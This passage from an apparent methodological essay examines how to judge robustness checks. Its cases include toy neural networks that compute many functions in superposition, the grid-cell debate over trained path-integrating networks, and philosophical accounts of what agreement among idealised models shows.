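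Which codewords are used hardly matters, as long as they overlap little and use the neurons evenly. Most of what remains unexplained is the variation among the large weights. These weights are smaller for neurons that belong to more codewords, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation, but they vary nearly as much when every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

This solution did not depend on removing the embedding. With W_E restored but the residual connection still absent, the network learned codewords of the same length, and the three fitted numbers changed by less than 1%. Narrowing the embedding from 1,000 dimensions to 50 made the errors less even, with a coefficient of variation of 0.20, so the finding is less clear for narrow embeddings.

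### A different claim from the original one

On lone positive features, the new network's shared code has at least 38% more squared error than the naive solution, so the network does not do what the 2025 network seemed to do. Its response to a lone positive feature is about 0.81 times the correct value, because weaker outputs also reduce the interference with other outputs. The diagonal of B therefore sums to about 81. Because B has rank 50, its squared entries must sum to at least 81²/50, or about 131. Its squared distance from the identity is then at least 131 − 162 + 100 = 69, compared with 50 for the naive network.

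The comparison of errors between features does not show this, because it measures each output's error only on inputs where that output's own feature is positive. Most of the squared error comes from small false responses of about 0.08v in each of the other 99 outputs. A later layer could remove many of these with a threshold, but this network has no activation function at its output. It remains true that all 100 functions share neurons and have similar, moderate errors, but the claim that 50 neurons can beat the naive squared loss does not hold.

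Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so a separate replication is useful. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, retrained the task without the residual connection at four widths, each with twice as many features as neurons. They then set features to 0 or 1 and tested whether a linear rule applied to the neurons' pre-ReLU inputs could detect whether a given feature was active. For the hardest feature to detect, the rule works when the number of active features is below the limit in the table.

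| Neurons | Fourth-power loss | Squared loss | Untrained random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 1.07 | 8.91 |

The loss determined the outcome at every width, and it still did when Borobia and colleagues doubled the number of features per neuron or p. However, most of the fourth-power network's advantage over the squared-loss network is also present in random weights. Training raised the limit by only 1.3 to 1.8 active features. They also found that interference in the random weights was close to its theoretical minimum, so nearly optimal geometry alone is not evidence that a network learned anything. When they froze random input weights and trained only the output weights, the limit stayed near the untrained level, which shows that the gain from training comes from learning the code.

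### Which assumptions were load-bearing

This case involves two separate claims: that the squared loss falls below 0.0833 on sparse inputs, and that the neurons serve all the features about equally.

| Assumption | Replacement | Loss below 0.0833 | Neurons serve all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels | Clean labels | Load-bearing | Load-bearing under squared error, but not needed with higher exponents |
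| This particular mixing matrix | A random symmetric one of suitable size | Not load-bearing | Not load-bearing |
| Exponent above 2, with clean labels | Squared error | Does not apply | Load-bearing |
| Exponent of exactly 4 | 2.5, 3, 6 or 8 | Does not apply | Not load-bearing |
| Wide embedding, without the residual connection | No embedding | Does not apply | Not load-bearing |

The last column follows the same pattern as the grokking experiments in which either of two settings was enough. Mixed labels with squared error lead to shared neurons, as do clean labels with a higher exponent, but clean labels with squared error do not. Testing the remaining combination, mixed labels with a higher exponent, would show whether the codewords still appear when the labels are mixed.

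The mixing also requires both a residual connection and an embedding W_E whose rows are not orthogonal. If either is missing, M is zero, so removing one would have been enough to expose the problem. Replacing the random embedding with an orthogonal one is probably the easiest test, because it leaves the rest of the architecture unchanged.

Choosing a higher exponent is itself an idealisation. Training a network to compute many functions under cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, would be a more relevant test than trying more exponents.

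### Pairwise ANDs

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied a different task, with no embedding or residual connection. The network receives 100 inputs that are each 0 or 1, usually with three active, and must compute whether both inputs are active for each of the 4,950 pairs. The standard version has 1,000 ReLU neurons with biases, followed by a linear readout.

The trained network again uses two values for its input weights, but every neuron has a nonzero weight for every input. In a representative neuron, about three quarters of the weights are near 0.1 and the rest are near −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their two weights. The table shows each group's activity with a bias of 0.05, ignoring other inputs.

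| Active inputs | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs disturb these values, but the readout averages over many neurons in each group, so the error falls as the network gets wider. The network still used the shared circuit with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair of inputs its own neuron, so sharing in this task does not require a shortage of neurons.

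Newgas used an error based on squares, so sharing does not always require an exponent above 2. But the loss gave equal total weight to three groups of pairs: those with no active inputs, one active input and two active inputs. With three active inputs, 4,656 pairs have no active inputs and only three have two, so an error on a pair with two active inputs counted about 1,550 times as much as an error on a pair with none. The earlier calculation, which reduced the penalty for false responses to absent features, showed that such weighting can favour sharing. Retraining with every pair weighted equally would show whether the circuit depends on the weighting.

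Sparsity also matters. Newgas found that the network tended to learn cruder solutions once ten or more inputs were active, especially when it had no more neurons than inputs. In one, the output for a pair was roughly 0.4 times the number of active inputs in that pair. In another, the input weights stayed at their random starting values and only the readout learned.

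## Judging what survival or failure shows

In the compressed-computation case, one failed variant settled the question, because the advantage vanished when the labels were clean. But researchers often agree about which variants failed and disagree about what the failures show. Neuroscientists had a long dispute of this kind over grid cells.

### Networks that track their own position

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region beside the hippocampus. Each one fires whenever the animal reaches a point of a hexagonal lattice that covers its surroundings. The cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. The hippocampus contains place cells, which usually fire in only one or a few places. Grid cells probably help with path integration, which means tracking your position by adding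 up your movements.

To find out why the brain would use such a pattern, researchers train recurrent networks to do path integration. These networks carry their activity from one time step to the next. The network receives a starting position and a series of velocities and has to output its position. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that such networks develop hexagonal grid cells if their activity cannot be negative. Earlier conference papers had made similar claims.

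In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser, loss, dropout (randomly silencing neurons during training), seed, and the code in which the network had to report its position. They chose settings near those known to produce grid cells, and used a lenient test that counted a network as possibly having grid cells if a single unit scored above 0.8 on a measure of hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few passed even this test, and the code for position had the largest effect on whether they passed.

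| Code for the network's output | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical coordinates | No grid cells |
| Distance and angle | No grid cells |
| Simulated place cells, each a Gaussian bump | No grid cells |
| Bump minus a wider bump (difference of Gaussians) | Very rarely grid cells |
| The same, with each bump normalised (difference of softmaxes) | Grid cells at suitable widths |

The last two rows look almost the same. The papers that Schaeffer and colleagues tested described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but the code used a difference of softmaxes. Networks trained on the version the papers described did not develop grid cells.

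### Why the code for place matters

The theory that Sorscher and colleagues proposed explains this difference. In a simplified version of the problem, the best internal representation consists of the strongest patterns in the correlations between the simulated place cells. If the place cells all have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, these patterns are waves. For a narrow bump of height α₁ and width σ₁ minus a wide one of height α₂ and width σ₂, the strength of waves with spatial frequency k is proportional to

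S(k) = [α₁σ₁² exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂² exp(−σ₂²k²/2)]².

With a single bump (α₂ = 0), S is largest at k = 0, which is a constant and not a repeating pattern. Normalising the two bumps makes α₁σ₁² equal to α₂σ₂², so S(0) is zero and the peak moves to

k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

If the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the strongest waves have a wavelength of about 6.5σ₁, or 78 cm when σ₁ is 12 cm. Non-negative activity then favours combining three such waves at 60 degrees to each other, which makes a hexagonal lattice. If the bumps have equal heights instead, S is about 100 times as large at k = 0 as at its other peak, so the constant component is the strongest.

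The formula also shows that the lattice spacing is proportional to the width of the simulated place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing did rise with this width. Because the researcher chooses the width, the networks can't predict the spacing in the brain. Almost every network also had only one module, whereas a rodent has several.

### Two readings of one sweep

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that path integration alone does not produce grid cells and that researchers had built the pattern into the target. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grid cells appear when, and only when, the theory predicts them. By their count, grid cells appeared in 10% of the 11,000 networks, but in close to 100% of those that met two conditions taken from the theory.

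Both percentages can be right because they have different denominators, and neither is a property of grid cells. The 10% would have fallen if Schaeffer and colleagues had tried five more codes that don't work, and risen if they had left out the coordinate codes.

The superposition autoencoder shows how arbitrary such a share can be. With two equally important features, one dimension and uniform active values, opposed weights beat the aligned solution when p is below 4/7. Given this same boundary, a researcher who samples p evenly between 0 and 1 will find that opposed weights win at 57% of settings, while one who samples evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1 will find that they win at 92%.

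The share of settings in which a result survives is meaningful only if there is a reason to sample the settings in those proportions. Seeds meet this condition because a random number generator draws them, and anyone who repeats the experiment will draw from the same source. If a result holds for nine seeds in ten, that fraction estimates the probability that it will hold for a new seed. In the grokking factorial, nine of the sixteen combinations were reliable, but this does not estimate how often networks grok in general. It might if the sixteen combinations were a random sample of the configurations people use.

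A more useful test is whether the theory sorts the settings correctly. It predicts no lattices outside the region where S has a suitable peak, and lattices in most networks inside it. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the first prediction. Inside the region, they trained 1,086 networks on differences of Gaussians, and only one did better than the networks with softmax targets. Two others with the same settings as that one but different seeds did poorly. Beating the softmax networks is a demanding criterion, since a network could have some grid cells and still do worse. But most of the 1,086 were also no better than filtered random noise, so the theory's condition looks necessary but not sufficient.

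Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argued this point in a rejoinder, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They also found that replacing tanh with ReLU increased square symmetry more than hexagonal symmetry, although according to the theory non-negative activity favours hexagons. They tested new code from the other side in which plain Gaussian targets gave square lattices. The code used a different architecture with 50% dropout. When they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimiser, the lattices disappeared, but the network could still track its position.

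One disagreement was only about the range of widths tested. Sorscher and colleagues called the result robust to the width of the simulated place cells after testing widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues called it sensitive after testing 8 to 20 cm, and found the same sensitivity in larger networks that matched those in the reply. A result that is stable over the narrow range can easily be fragile over the wide one. For the brain, the relevant range is the one that real place cells occupy.

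### What the failures rule out

The fragility itself may not matter much. In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review from January 2026, Dorrell and Whittington call the fine-tuning interesting but "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use the parameters that work. They see a more "existential threat" in the shape of the simulated place cells. The theory requires a difference of Gaussians, but a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better.

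I think this is the right way to look at it in terms of the three kinds of assumption that Kuorikoski and colleagues distinguish.

The code for place was at first a convenient stand-in for whatever the hippocampus supplies. Once the failures showed that the grid pattern depends on it, Sorscher and colleagues could keep their explanation only by treating the code as part of the mechanism. The explanation then requires the brain to use such a code, and more training runs cannot show whether it does.

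*Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) used 320 recording sessions to check whether real place cells cover space as evenly as the theory requires. The 2023 rejoinder cites it as evidence that they probably don't. Schaeffer and colleagues had also trained networks on more realistic targets, with several fields per place cell and widths from 6 cm to 1 metre. These networks tracked position as well as the earlier ones but had no grid cells. Because the experiment changed the number of fields and their widths together, it doesn't show which change was responsible.

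The failures do not show that path integration is irrelevant, because the term "grid cells" covers several results to be explained. Training on a difference of Gaussians without path integration gives hexagonal patterns, but Dorrell and Whittington point out that their orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which nobody sees in animals. Adding path integration aligns the two groups. They separate these results by optimising a non-negative code for position under four combinations of assumptions, without using differences of Gaussians as targets. Unlike a nonlinear objective, a linear one keeps rewarding the code for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart.

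| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregularly placed fields | Several modules of grid cells |

These results hold when there are few neurons. With more neurons than positions to distinguish, all four combinations give place cells. Aligned grids in this model therefore depend on both path integration and a shortage of neurons. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when they combine path integration, a code for position and biological constraints such as low, non-negative activity, but that the exact set of necessary constraints is still unclear. They include their own theory in the review, so a reader might want independent confirmation.

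*Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) describes a network that does path integration without any grid cells. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026), a network learned to predict its next sensory input and developed both grid cells and place cells, although its target contained no place cells. Each of its recurrent neurons had to be either excitatory or inhibitory, as in the brain. Removing this constraint cut the number of grid cells from 58 to 3. This drop does not settle whether the grid cells depend on the constraint, because ten other seeds with the constraint gave an average of 30 grid cells with a standard deviation of 19, which puts 3 only about 1.4 standard deviations below the average. Running several seeds without the constraint would make a fairer comparison.

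### Objections to learning from agreement

Suppose instead that every variant gives the same result. Levins thought that agreement among models with different simplifications was a reason to believe the result. In 1993, the philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If all the models are false, they may agree because of something they share.

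In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen (2026) accepts part of this objection. An observation supports a result to the extent that the result makes the observation more likely, and deriving the same result from another model doesn't change that likelihood. Twelve autoencoders that all use superposition are therefore evidence about autoencoders, since none of the twelve runs measured a language model.

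The grid-cell literature includes evidence from animals, which runs of toy networks don't provide. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in which removing one type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals got worse at path integration. Similarly, the finding that feature overlaps shrink roughly as 1/m in four families of language models is better evidence about language models than another toy network with the same exponent would be.

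Woodward (2006) and Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) raised the related problem that the variants may share false assumptions nobody has replaced. On the strictest version of this view, robustness analysis achieves nothing until the modeller has dealt with every idealisation.

Compressed computation is a good test of this objection. Replacing the mixing matrix with a random symmetric one left the low loss almost unchanged. A researcher who tried ten such matrices would have found that the results agreed, but the claim about computing 100 functions would still have been wrong, because all ten variants had mixed labels. The objection is right about that claim but understates what the researcher would have learned, because the agreement would have shown that the structure of the original embedding did not cause the low loss.

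### Ruling out false assumptions as the source

Kuorikoski and colleagues defend robustness analysis as a way to show that a result doesn't come from a particular false assumption, which makes it more likely that the result comes from the mechanism the models share. They do not treat agreement between models as a substitute for data.

Their argument needs the models to be independent, in the sense that learning that the result follows from the mechanism plus one simplification should not change your expectation of whether it follows from the mechanism plus another. Harris argued in 2021 that this condition fails, because the models share the mechanism. It certainly fails for toy networks, since anyone who sees superposition in a ReLU network will become more confident of finding it in a GELU network.

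Lehtinen replies that robustness analysis should produce this shift in expectation, and proposes two rules for it. When a result follows from a new set of assumptions, we should become more confident that each of them is needed. When it follows without some assumption, we should become less confident that this assumption is needed, and if the assumption was part of the original family of models, we should conclude that it isn't. We learn a lot only if we had seriously suspected that the result depended on the discarded assumption, so we learn almost nothing by swapping GELU for the very similar SiLU.

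If superposition in the autoencoder survives a change from ReLU to sigmoid, it does not depend on ReLU's sharp corner. This raises confidence that it depends on the parts of the setup that stayed the same, which include tied weights and squared error as well as sparsity. Each successful replacement should therefore make a researcher more suspicious of the idealisations not yet replaced, and the next variant should change something that all the successful ones have in common.

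The stronger form of the second rule can mislead when either of two assumptions is enough to produce the result. In the grokking factorial, the rule correctly implies that neither weight decay nor readout normalisation is necessary, but it would be a mistake to infer that both can be dropped at once. Lehtinen uses a weaker rule for a similar case, in which a cause outside the models could also produce the result. The factorial shows that the same caution is needed inside the family of models.

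McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that accounts like these treat logical truths as evidence. A result that follows from some assumptions has always followed from them, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from deriving it. Lehtinen answers that modellers are not perfect reasoners. The bound on compressed computation is a good example, because it always followed from the size of the network, but knowing it would still have changed how people interpreted the low loss.

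Toy networks also fall between mathematical models and experiments, which Lehtinen treats separately. Repeating an experiment can add something, unlike repeating a derivation. Training is closer to an experiment, because a new seed can change the outcome. Lehtinen notes that the same program can give different results on different machines, and Ootani's networks gave different results when only the number of processor threads changed.

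### Covering all the alternatives

Fuller and Schulz gave another reply in 2021 that avoids the question of how much each variant adds. They argued that a set of idealised models can support a conclusion if their idealisations together cover every possibility. The researcher then doesn't need to know which possibility is true, because the result holds in all of them.

Training runs rarely show that a result holds for every alternative. After testing six activation functions, a seventh might still behave differently. A short proof can cover many more. The earlier argument that a network with tanh gains almost nothing from storing two features in opposite directions used only one fact about tanh, that flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. The argument therefore applies to every function with that symmetry when there are no biases, including untested ones.

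Dorrell and colleagues' theorem on modular representations similarly covers every strength of correlation, so nobody needs to test correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 separately. But the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, so it does not cover cases where reconstruction is imperfect.

A researcher can sometimes combine the two approaches by grouping the alternatives by a theoretically relevant property, then testing a few from each group. For output functions, the groups might be functions that suppress negative values, symmetrical functions, and everything else. Surprises are most likely in the last group, so it deserves extra runs.

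### Eliminating rival explanations

Schupbach's 2018 account starts from explanations instead of assumptions. A new variant is worth running if some rival explanation accounts for all the results so far but predicts that this variant will fail. If the variant succeeds, it rules out that rival. Variants that differ in many ways but cannot rule out any rival add little.

Word embeddings arrange the months in a circle. Months appearing together in sentences could explain this, and so could a hidden variable such as the time of year. Karkada and colleagues removed the sentences in which months appear together and the circle survived, which eliminated the first explanation. Training on ten more collections of ordinary text would have eliminated neither explanation, though it would have looked like a more thorough robustness check.

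Schupbach's formal proof assumes that the favoured explanation makes the next success almost certain. Lehtinen objects that a researcher could be that certain only if the assumption being changed already seemed irrelevant, in which case the test is trivial.

This objection seems too strong when the rival explanation is definite. Suppose a researcher gives equal odds to two explanations of superposition in the ReLU autoencoder: that an output floor at zero is enough, and that the sharp corner is needed. A sigmoid has the floor but no corner, so the researcher might expect it to succeed with probability 0.95 under the first explanation and 0.05 under the second. The overall probability of success is then 0.5, and a success raises the probability of the first explanation from 0.5 to 0.95. The success is informative because the researcher was unsure of the explanation that made it nearly certain.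 Lehtinen's point applies when the favoured explanation is vague about which assumptions matter, because then it doesn't make any particular success nearly certain.

The calculation also shows where Schupbach's account is weakest, because it divides all the probability between two explanations. In the compressed-computation case, nobody had considered the correct explanation at first, and eliminating the others would not have revealed it.

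### From the toy network to the real one

Harris also argued that a robust result in models does not automatically carry over to real systems. Lehtinen answers that evidence can support a result indirectly. Suppose a model gives one result that researchers can check and another that they cannot. Evidence for the first also supports the second if both depend on the same assumptions, which robustness analysis can establish. In Lehtinen's main example, climate models reproduce past temperatures and project future ones, and the past temperature record supports the projections only if both results hold under the same changes to the models.

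Confirming one result from a toy model doesn't necessarily support the others, as the work on correlated features shows. Suppose researchers confirmed that a large language model recovers more features than it has dimensions. This would give little reason to believe the claim, also drawn from the autoencoder, that interference is noise to be filtered out, because that claim depends on features being independent and the confirmed result doesn't.

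This suggests an order of work in which the researcher first finds out which assumptions each result needs, then checks those assumptions in the real system, and then looks for a result that depends on the same assumptions and can be measured there. In the grid-cell dispute, researchers spent years on the first step before anyone tested the shape and spread of real place cells against the theory.

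### From outcomes to claims

The table applies when the researcher has fixed the target result, threshold and measure in advance and has retuned each variant. A control in the table is a run in which the proposed mechanism cannot operate, such as the autoencoder with a linear output.

| Outcome | Claim it supports | Next test | Sign that something went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result survives every single change | No replaced idealisation is needed by itself, for the alternatives tried | Change everything at once, then change something all the variants share | The control passes too, or every run is at the ceiling |
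| It survives single changes but fails when all change together | At least one combination of idealisations matters | A small factorial on the likeliest suspects | The combined variant cannot fit its training data |
| It fails when a convenient assumption changes | That idealisation is load-bearing relative to this alternative | A second alternative that departs in the opposite direction | A different learning rate or a longer run restores the result |
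| It fails when part of the proposed mechanism is removed | The mechanism contributes, as predicted | Check that real systems have this part | The change also made the task impossible |
| It appears only in a narrow range of settings | The result holds in that range | Predict the edges from theory, then measure where real systems lie | The case rests on the share of settings that worked |
| It keeps its direction but changes in size | The qualitative claim holds, but the number depends on the setup | More seeds, and a measure without a ceiling | The average leaves out runs that never finished |
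| The headline number survives but the mechanism differs | The network can do the task under both assumptions | Apply the same deletion test to baseline and variant | Two measures of the mechanism disagree about the baseline |
| Seeds disagree under identical settings | The result has some probability of occurring | More seeds, reported as a rate | The paper shows only the best run |
| The control gives the result as well | Something other than the proposed mechanism is enough | Write out the exact task the network is solving and look for an unlisted assumption | The control still contains the mechanism in another form |
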